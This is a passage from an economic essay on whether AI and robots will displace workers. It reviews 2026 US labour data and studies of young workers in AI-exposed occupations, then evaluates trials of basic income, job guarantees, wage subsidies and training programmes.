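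American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers in this period, so the total loss was about 400,000 jobs in a country with well over 100 million. The national figure is less certain than the local comparison because it depends on a model of how areas trade with one another. In Germany, which had many more robots per worker, Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced factory jobs but new service jobs offset the loss. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones.

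Robots of this generation could lift and weld in a factory but could not clean a hotel room, so they were more like the early tractor than the Farmall. The American results still show that a machine that replaces people in only a few tasks can lower pay and employment for the people who used to do those tasks.

### What a lost job costs

A low unemployment rate can hide large losses, because people who take a worse job count as employed. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania tax records to follow workers who had been with the same firm for at least six years. It compared those who left during mass layoffs in the early 1980s, when their firm had shrunk by at least 30 percent, with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left, dropped steeply when they did, and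 were still about 25 percent lower five or six years later.

This estimate excludes anyone who had a full calendar year without earnings in the state, so it misses the people who never worked again. Pennsylvania's steel industry was also collapsing at the time, which made other well-paid work hard to find. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier earnings over twenty years if the layoffs came when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If AI displaced many people at once, each would therefore probably lose more than someone who loses a job today.

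Long-serving workers lose so much partly because they were well paid for knowing one firm's machines and methods. A kitchen hand who changes restaurants has less of this pay to lose, but has smaller savings to live on between jobs.

### The American labour market in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, below the 10.2 percent in Leontief's 1983 interview. According to Rainey, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs. Unemployment fell anyway because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist quoted by Rainey called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everybody who wants work already has it.

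The loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to mean much. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) gives a margin of error of about 122,000 in either direction for the monthly change, so employment may have grown. The slow hiring over the year to September, when employment grew by an average of only 48,000 a month, is more significant than any single month's figure.

The bureau's October figures also show how little the unemployment rate reveals about people with the least schooling. Out of every 100 adults over 25 without a high school diploma, 42 had a job, fewer than three were unemployed and 55 were outside the labour force. Many of the 55 are retired, since older people are more likely to have left school early. But the group's unemployment rate of 5.8 percent would be the same even if half of the 55 had given up looking for work. The rate is also erratic, and was 4.3 percent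 a month earlier. Across all education levels, six million Americans were outside the labour force but wanted a job.

Companies have attributed relatively few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's December article "Goldman crunches the layoff math". That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Layoff counts also leave out any jobs that companies don't fill because of AI.

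The labour share gives more support to the pessimists. In December 2026 International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the third quarter. The share for the whole year may be below half for the first time since 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60 percent in earlier examples. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts a falling share when machines take over tasks faster than people gain new ones. Large profits at a few technology companies would also lower the share, even if nobody lost a job.

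### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The payroll company ADP processes pay for one in six American workers, and its records show changes in hiring within weeks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed occupations.

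They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations.

Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had also risen by 10 percent in the exposed occupations, they would now have 110 young workers for every 89 they actually have, so the shortfall is 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

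Firms hired fewer of these young workers rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to records of how customers use Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly ask AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

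The study does not claim to show that AI caused the decline. Part of it could reflect a more general problem for graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Exposed occupations employ more graduates than others. In the study's main statistical comparison, young people's employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

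Allowing for education may remove some of AI's real effect, though, if AI harms young people by replacing what they learned at college. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and a similar one appears in jobs that do not require a degree. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the update, adds that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, especially in education, health care and public administration. AI probably caused some of the decline, but the 19 percent figure is better read as an upper estimate of its effect on young workers.

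Only a small share of the people in this study have few marketable skills. The sample contains only full-time workers, mostly at larger firms, and has too few from shops, hotels and restaurants. Young people in occupations less exposed to AI, which include much manual work, were finding more jobs.

### Danish firms that use chatbots

If AI explains the decline in hiring, the decline should be largest at the firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment. The workers came from eleven occupations that chatbots can help with, including accounting, clerical work, journalism and software development.

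Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. The two groups' earnings and hours moved together so closely that the researchers can rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. They also found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI was falling in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not.

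At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some users moved into new occupations, especially IT support and clerical work, which do not require formal qualifications. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. These changes fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that people can take up new tasks, though too few workers changed occupations to raise average pay.

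The Danish results weaken the case that AI caused the fall in young people's employment, but they do not refute it. Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with non-users, so they would miss any effect of AI on both groups. A firm that expects AI to do junior work in a few years may stop hiring juniors before it uses AI itself, just as breeders reared fewer colts before most farms had a tractor. Firms that use AI may also take customers from those that do not. The Danish data end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and AI systems could complete far less work on their own than in 2026.

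Other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in exposed occupations and that unemployment hardly changed. It cites work by Dominski and Lee that links greater exposure to lower employment and shorter hours. The findings differ partly because researchers measure exposure in different ways. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations use little AI now but could use a lot, so they count as exposed when researchers measure potential use but not when they measure current use.

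### Why AI has replaced so few people

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they did. The United States now has a shortage of radiologists and more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) explains this with an argument by Garicano, Li and Wu that a job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do together. A radiologist also compares a scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the report. If AI takes over reading the scan, the rest of the job remains, and cheaper scans may lead hospitals to order more of them.

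Smith makes a similar argument in a September 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, called "AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs". The number of translators has not fallen, although machine translation is cheap and good. AI writes much of software developers' code, but they are a growing share of the workforce because they now spend their time deciding what it should write and checking the result. In a Census Bureau survey, 10 percent of the firms that used AI said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it had introduced a task nobody did before. Most firms reported no change in their number of staff, but more reported an increase than a decrease.

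Smith also cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it. About 320,000 of the new jobs are in the industries that build and equip data centres. Hourly earnings at electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 percent in a year. These are good jobs for people without degrees, but most require training, and they depend on companies continuing to build, since an electrician complements AI much less once a data centre is finished.

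Smith argues that American employment is healthy overall, citing the near-record share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. That figure combines men and women, so the large rise in women's employment in the second half of the twentieth century offsets the fall in men's. About 95 percent of men in this age group had jobs in the 1960s, compared with about 86 percent in recent years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that software is a good test of whether capable AI leads to mass layoffs, because few regulations prevent software firms from replacing their staff. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, they conclude that capable AI does not lead to mass layoffs, and that most other professions will be even better protected than software.

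The argument that workers are protected because their jobs bundle many tasks also applied to horses. Before the Farmall took over the rest of the work on corn farms, an observer could have argued that ploughing was only one task within the job of farm work. Bundling protects workers while machines can do only some of their tasks. This explains why AI has displaced few people so far, but it does not show that AI cannot displace more later. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes supporting research by Seegmiller and colleagues, which found that demand for workers fell between 2014 and 2023 in jobs where AI directly replaced most of the tasks.

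People may have an advantage over horses because a customer or a court can hold them responsible for mistakes. This gives a hospital a reason to keep a radiologist even if AI can do every task. But this advantage helps professionals who sign reports more than people who wash dishes.

### Office work before physical work

Language models reverse the usual story of automation, in which machines replace the least-educated workers first. This is because the models work with text and code, while many low-paid jobs consist mainly of moving things, cleaning or caring for people.

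*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) compares two jobs that Jason Furman held at the Council of Economic Advisers. He was a junior economist there in the 1990s and was running the council when it published its report on men outside the labour force. Furman thinks AI could now do 95 percent of the junior job, namely analysing data and writing memos and speeches. The other 5 percent was accompanying his boss on trips and doing things like fetching a new tie when the boss spilled something on the old one. Running the council was mostly meetings, testimony and persuasion, which he thinks AI cannot do. On this view, whether AI can do a job depends on what the job involves rather than on how clever the worker is.

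AI models are getting better at software work very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half of the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, and a model that fails half of the time still needs someone to catch its mistakes. But most of the employment studies above cover years when AI could do only a small part of what it can do now.

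Robots have further to go, and their price is no longer the main obstacle. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. If Neo could not do a chore on its own, a 1X employee could control it remotely. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, an employee controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The following month another company, Figure, reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, which was useful work but required only the same repeated movement.

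The formula for the highest possible pay shows why the robot's output matters more than its price. A rent of $499 a month is about $16 a day. If the robot did a tenth as much cleaning as a person, competition would limit a cleaner's pay to about $160 a day, which is no threat to most cleaners. If it did as much as a person, the limit would be $16, far below what anyone in a rich country can live on. If the robot needed a full-time human operator, the operator's wage would add to its cost. But the operator could live in a poorer country, and a cleaner in Chicago would then be competing with a lower-paid worker abroad as well as with the machine.

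Hiring in 2026 shows little sign that machines have reached this point. Couriers and messengers gained 71,000 jobs between February and October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Smith reports that lorry drivers are doing fine. Manual workers have some time, but nobody knows how much. AI that writes software and designs experiments can also help engineers develop better robots, so automation of physical work may catch up with automation of office work faster than robotics' slow progress so far would suggest.

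### Office workers looking for manual jobs

Even if robots remain clumsy, AI could hurt workers with few marketable skills by pushing other people to compete for their jobs. When American cities switched to dial telephones, some women who would have been operators took lower-paid work in restaurants. Office workers displaced by AI could do the same on a larger scale.

Suppose a town has 1,000 low-paid jobs at $100 a day, and 100 people who have lost office jobs start applying for them. If employers hire 5 percent more people whenever pay falls by 10 percent, pay has to fall to about $81 for everyone to have a job. If a minimum wage keeps pay at $100, there are still only 1,000 jobs for 1,100 people. Employers may then prefer an applicant with a degree to one with a criminal record or poor English, so the people left without work may never have had office jobs.

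Several things could soften this effect. Many office workers are too old for heavy physical work or live on savings while they look for a better job. If AI makes legal advice or insurance cheaper, households have more to spend on restaurants and home repairs, which creates manual jobs. In the Danish results, chatbots even seem to have helped some people without formal qualifications move into office jobs.

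So far, office workers have not moved into low-paid jobs in large numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI, but not quite enough to make up for losses in more exposed ones, and that base pay has hardly changed in response. Experienced office workers, who are far more numerous, have mostly kept their jobs. Whether low-paid workers gain or lose from AI over the next few years may depend mainly on how long experienced office workers keep those jobs. As long as AI replaces few office workers, the relative pay of manual work could rise, which would undo some of what less-educated men have lost since 1980. Seegmiller describes the change in demand from educated to manual workers as "a 50-year trend in the making".

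### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts differ enormously, and many economists decline to make one. Weldon reports in *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* that when Chicago Booth's Clark Center asked a panel of prominent economists about AI and jobs, their answers were mostly uncertain. Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, which would leave most jobs as they are. He assumed that firms would profitably automate fewer than 5 percent of tasks in that decade, a figure based on early language models that now looks much too low. In 2025 economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers eventually and to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition. The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI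 company Anthropic, who is not an economist. He said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Earlier predictions of this kind have failed. In 1965, the year he published his reassuring argument about machines and wages, Herbert Simon also predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

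### Employment as a late indicator

One would expect an unemployment rate of 4 percent whether AI will never become a general substitute for people or just has not become one yet, so we cannot use it to determine which is true. Similarly, an employment survey of American farm horses and mules would have looked best in 1918, just before their long decline.

If hiring beginners is the human counterpart of breeding horses, the payroll data are more worrying than the unemployment rate. A firm loses money at first when it trains a junior accountant, and expects to earn it back when the accountant becomes more useful. If it expects AI to do the senior work too by then, the training is a bad investment, as rearing a colt was when engines were replacing horses.

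The resemblance to the colts is limited, because hiring has declined only in some occupations. Colts could be trained only to pull, but young Americans who cannot get into occupations exposed to AI are finding more work in other occupations. The parallel would be closer if employers hired fewer young people for every kind of work, including cleaning, care and construction, while older workers kept their jobs. Even then, unemployment might not rise much if many young people stopped looking for work.

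## Field experiments with cash, jobs, wage subsidies and training

Governments can help people whose work earns little by giving them money, offering them a job, topping up their pay or training them for better-paid work. Researchers have tested all four in randomised controlled trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the help. The lottery makes the people who get help and those who don't similar at the start, so later differences between the two groups come from the programme or from chance.

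Experiments need a comparison group because people's circumstances change anyway. In one Finnish trial of basic income, the share of the comparison group with a job rose from 8 to 18 percent in a year, according to the American Economic Association. Employment rose just as fast among people who received the payments. Without the comparison group, researchers might have concluded that the payments more than doubled recipients' employment.

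### Cash payments in four countries

Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four trials of guaranteed incomes, but flawed random assignment, dropouts and misreported earnings make their results hard to interpret. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful trial by the research organisation OpenResearch. Two charities in Texas and Illinois made the payments from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, their average household income was about $29,900, and 58 percent had a job at the start.

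The Finnish government gave a basic income to people who had been receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. The payment was the same size as the benefit, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the payment if they found it (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022, *Removing welfare traps*).

The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid for a pilot that over two million people applied to join. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, selected people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. About 94 percent of them had paid work.

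In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Adults in 80 other villages received the same payments for only two years. In another group of villages, each household received a lump sum worth as much as the two-year payments.

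| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Comparison group | Effect on work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,000 adults with low incomes | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 people paid $50 a month | Employment down 4.1 points (± 3.3), hours down 1.4 a week (± 1.2) |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years | Others on the same benefit | No significant change in the first year |
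| Germany | 107 single adults | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1,580 similar adults | Employment down 0.3 points (± 4.9), hours down 1.3 a week (± 2.0) |
| Kenya | All adults in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | 100 villages without payments | No significant change in total hours after about 2 years |

The figures after the ± signs are 95 percent margins of error. The American ones come from a 2025 revision, in which Vivalt and colleagues put the fall in employment at 3.9 percentage points. Their estimate combines surveys, which showed a fall of 2.2 points, with employers' reports to state agencies, which showed 6.6.

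Weekly hours fell by almost the same amount in the American and German trials. The estimated effect on employment was 3.8 points more negative in the American trial, but the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The German trial was too small to rule out a fall in employment as large as the American one.

American recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Their partners also worked less. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents, leaving it 72 cents better off.

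Neither trial supports the hope of some basic income supporters that it will let people hold out for better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked about dozens of features of participants' jobs and found no improvement, and they can rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Participants in the German trial changed employers no more often than the comparison group. Few American participants started businesses, and those businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

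The Finnish trial tested whether unemployed people stay out of work because a job would cost them their benefits. Taxes and lost benefits normally took 66 percent of a monthly wage of €2,000, but only 43 percent for recipients of the basic income, according to *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects*, by the economic research institute VATT. Recipients who found such a job therefore kept €1,140 instead of €680, but recipients still worked no more days in the first year than other unemployed people. Employment grew slightly faster among recipients in the second year, but a reform of unemployment benefits in 2018 may explain that. Something other than a lack of financial reward apparently kept most of these people out of work, perhaps health problems or employers' reluctance to hire them.

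In Kenya, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income* that adults in the long-term villages did less paid farm work for others and more work in their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming grew by 25 percent, and their revenue minus costs (not counting the family's own labour) nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops and other retail. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

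Many American cities have run smaller pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for such payments, and its review includes participants' own accounts and programmes without a randomly chosen comparison group. The Finnish comparison group's experience is a good reason to be cautious about such evidence, especially since many of the pilots ran while the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

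### Why cash improved health in Germany but not in America

The results of the American and German trials differ much more clearly on health than on work. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the American payments greatly reduced stress and made it easier to afford food, but only for a short time. Recipients visited hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

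*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that mental health in the German pilot improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. An improvement of 0.31 would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 62 percent of it. The American researchers ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which would move that person to above only about 51 percent. In Germany, nearly all of the overall improvement in wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments ended.

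Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient could decide alone how to use the money. American households had three members on average, so $1,000 a month came to about $333 per person. Germans also had nearly universal health insurance and stronger protection at work, so they could spend the money on improving their lives instead of urgent needs.

Savings may explain why the benefits lasted. German recipients saved €447 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years. Many would still have had some of this money 18 months later. American recipients spent nearly everything they received, mostly on everyday goods and services.

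The way the trials recruited people might also have affected the results. Germans applied to a widely publicised basic income experiment, and those who got nothing knew they had missed out on €43,200. Disappointment could have made the comparison group less happy and the payments look more effective. The American letters promised only "$50 or more" a month, so people in the comparison group got what they had expected. Bohmann and colleagues consider disappointment an unlikely explanation, and it is hard to believe it would last more than four years.

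Kenyan villagers were much poorer than participants in either of these trials. They spent 5 percent more than people in the comparison villages, almost all of the extra on food, and reported less depression. A small payment can do more for a business in a Kenyan village than in Dallas, because the owner needs less money to start and the neighbours also have more to spend. The lump sums increased business activity at least as much as the long-term payments, but improved mental health less. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because people who had put the money into a business had no further payments to rely on if it failed.

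The amount and duration of payments probably matter too. Low-income American mothers who received $333 a month in another trial did not work less, and neither did residents of Chelsea, Massachusetts, who received $400 a month for less than a year. Neither programme paid enough to live on without working.

### Guaranteed jobs and the value of working

Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna, was famous among researchers of unemployment before it tested a job guarantee. Its Marienthal district lost its textile factory at the start of the Depression, and the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied what happened next. People had much more free time but did less with it, and borrowed about half as many books from the library. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, jobs give people a daily routine, contact with others, a common purpose, status and something to do.

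In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the town. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the programme and summarise the results in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). They used a lottery to decide which of 62 participants would start a few months earlier, and also compared the town with similar towns. Nearly everyone accepted a job after a short preparation period. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and each eligible person worked about 555 more days during the programme. Participants also had more social contact and a more structured day, and felt more valued by others.

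People in Gramatneusiedl left short-term unemployment faster than people in the comparison towns, even though they could have stopped looking for ordinary work and waited to become eligible for a guaranteed job after nine months. Kasy and Lehner also found no signs that the guaranteed jobs replaced ordinary ones. These results come from a single small town, though, and other events there could have affected them.

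The programme cost the public about €220 a month per participant, after subtracting savings on benefits, extra tax revenue and the value of what participants produced. It raised each participant's income by €153. Giving participants the €220 in cash would have raised their incomes more, without requiring them to work. The job guarantee is therefore worth its cost only if a job's other benefits outweigh the €67 difference and the free time that participants gave up.

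Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) measured these other benefits more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They used a lottery to divide 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. The refugees lived in camps in Bangladesh, where residents depend on aid and have very few opportunities to work legally. For about two months, one group did paid work recording their neighbours' activities, another received about the same amount of money each week without working, and the third got neither. Paid work improved wellbeing substantially more than cash alone, which brought no clear improvement. Afterwards, 66 percent of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to work another week without pay.

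Cash alone did make people happier in the German pilot, but nearly all the participants had jobs, so the money added security to lives that already had the things Jahoda described. The refugees had no jobs and little else to do. People displaced by machines would be closer to the refugees' situation, and the results suggest that an income alone may not be enough for them.

It does not follow that people need paid work itself. The refugees' job got them out of their shelters, let them meet people and gave them a task that somebody wanted done. Voluntary work, a sports club or a course might do the same, but the trial did not test these. The job also lasted only two months, and people may enjoy a new job more than one they have done for years.

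Retirement gives another reason for doubt. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing identity*, found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. The researchers argue that this is because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. On this view, some of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social norm. If machines did most work, the norm might weaken and unemployment might hurt less, though Jahoda's findings suggest that people would still need something to fill the day.

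Kasy and Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people, and recommend a basic income as a general minimum and guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed, provided that the jobs are voluntary. People will accept a job that is good for them without being forced to, as the high acceptance rate in Gramatneusiedl suggests.

### How a wage subsidy keeps people in work

A job guarantee requires the government to find useful work for people. With a wage subsidy, private employers find the work, and the government makes up the difference between what the work is worth and what a person needs.

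Suppose a worker produces $8 worth of output an hour and needs $15 an hour to live. An employer will pay at most $8. If the law requires a wage of $15, the employer would lose $7 an hour by hiring the worker, and so won't. With a subsidy of $7 an hour, the employer pays $8, the worker gets $15, and the government spends $14,000 a year on someone who works 2,000 hours. Supporting the same person entirely with cash would cost $30,000. In the earlier example with a tractor rent of $6 a day and unchanged feed prices, the owner would have needed a subsidy of 30 cents a day to keep the horse at work.

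The subsidy has to grow as machines get better. If cheaper machines reduce the value of the worker's output to $3 an hour, the subsidy rises to $12. If supervision and mistakes also cost the employer $3 an hour, the worker adds nothing to the employer's income, and the government has to pay the whole $15 wage. Employing the person would then cost the public at least as much as paying them to stay at home, and the job would be worth subsidising only for the sake of the worker's wellbeing.

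| Output per hour | Cost of supervision and mistakes | Subsidy needed for $15 an hour | Saving compared with cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 | $0 | $7 | $8 |
| $8 | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| $3 | $0 | $12 | $3 |
| $3 | $3 | $15 | $0 |

Who receives the subsidy also matters. With a $15 minimum wage, the money has to go to the employer, since paying the worker would not reduce the employer's loss. With no minimum wage, if the subsidy goes to the worker, more people may look for work and employers may be able to pay less. An employer who cuts the wage from $8 to $7 takes a dollar of the subsidy. Kasy and Lehner add that a subsidy tied to work weakens a worker's position, because anyone who quits a bad job also loses the subsidy. A basic income strengthens it, because people keep the income when they leave.

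The United States subsidises low wages through the Earned Income Tax Credit, but it gives very little to people without dependent children. A programme called Paycheck Plus tested a larger credit for them in New York and Atlanta, for three years in each city. *The Health Effects Of Expanding The Earned Income Tax Credit*, by Courtin, Aloisi and colleagues, reports that the New York trial offered 5,968 people either a credit of up to $2,000 or the standard one of about $500. About 4,000 people took part in Atlanta.

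It raised recipients' incomes in both cities. In New York it also slightly increased employment, mainly among women, whose health-related quality of life also improved. It had no clear effect on employment in Atlanta. Even trials of this size are not very precise. With nearly 3,000 people in each New York group, about three-quarters of them working, the margin of error for employment is about 2 percentage points.

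The small effect on employment is not surprising, because the credit was small compared with the gap in the example. Someone who worked full-time at $8 an hour would have received at most an extra $1 an hour, a seventh of what they needed to reach $15. The money also arrived after people filed their taxes, sometimes more than a year after they did the work. Because it went to workers, it gave employers no reason to hire someone whose output was worth less than the minimum wage, which was at least $8.75 in New York from 2015.

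Paycheck Plus shows that a modest tax credit can make low-paid workers better off without causing them to work less. It did not test a subsidy large enough to get jobs for people whom nobody would otherwise hire. Past public job programmes often did little to raise participants' earnings after they left. That would be a serious failing in a programme meant to prepare people for ordinary jobs. It matters less for people whose work will never again be worth a living wage, because they need a permanent subsidy anyway.

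### Training and the people it selects

Training is meant to make the subsidy unnecessary by raising the value of people's work. General retraining programmes, which let unemployed people choose from a wide range of courses, have had disappointing results. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the main American programmes for unemployed adults in 28 areas. A lottery gave people access to basic services only, to basic services and individual help from staff, or to both of these and money for training. Individual help raised earnings, but adding money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. Many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, which would have reduced the difference.

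Sectoral programmes train people for particular jobs in industries that are short of workers, such as health care, information technology or manufacturing. They usually work closely with employers and help participants with problems such as transport and childcare. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which such programmes raised earnings by about an eighth to a third. The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment.

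One of the most successful training programmes is Year Up, which gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship. Fein and Hamadyk (2018), in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, report on a trial that assigned places by lottery among about 2,500 applicants. About a year and a half after the lottery, those who won a place were earning $1,895 (53 percent) more per quarter than the others. The programme cost about $28,000 per participant.

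These programmes choose their participants carefully. Year Up requires a high school diploma or its equivalent, and staff interview applicants to judge their motivation. In WorkAdvance, another sectoral programme, only about one applicant in five passed the screening, which included tests of reading and mathematics. The lottery took place after the screening, so both groups had passed it and comparing them is a fair test of the programme's effect on such people. But the trials provide little evidence about the people who failed. If a programme raises pay by 25 percent for the one applicant in five it accepts, the average gain across all applicants is only 5 percent.

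These programmes probably succeed partly because they screen applicants. Employers learn that graduates are reliable and can do the work, so they are willing to hire people they might otherwise have overlooked. A programme that accepted everyone would lose this advantage. Sectoral training therefore works best for capable people who lack a qualification or a way into the industry. It may do little for people who struggle to read, are in poor health or cannot keep regular hours, and these people are likely to be among those with the fewest marketable skills.

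Research on retraining workers exposed to AI has only recently begun. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million periods of government-funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who had received only help with finding a job. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who took more general training. "Learn to work with AI" may therefore be poor advice for many displaced workers. However, trainees were not chosen at random, and they may have been more determined than people who sought only help with finding a job. Most of the data also come from before AI could do much of the work in these occupations.

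Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, used savings, age, transferable skills and the number of nearby jobs to estimate which workers would cope best with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations whose workers are better placed than average to cope. But 6.1 million workers, many of them in clerical jobs, were both highly exposed and poorly prepared. The estimates are for occupations, and the study did not test whether training would help these workers.

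AI could also eliminate the jobs that successful programmes train people for. Year Up prepares many of its students for entry-level work in information technology and business, where American firms have hired fewer young people since 2022. In Denmark, though, some chatbot users moved into IT support, so prospects vary even within office work. Sectoral programmes can change what they teach faster than four-year degrees can, and they could switch to health care or electrical work, but this would help only if employers in those fields still needed workers.

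### From temporary trials to permanent support

The American and German participants all knew that the payments would last only three years. Someone who gives up a career for three years of payments may find it hard to return, so people might work less if they expected the money for life. A permanent income could also give them the confidence to start a business or a long course of study. American recipients took more steps to look for work in the final year, and after the payments ended, the difference in employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

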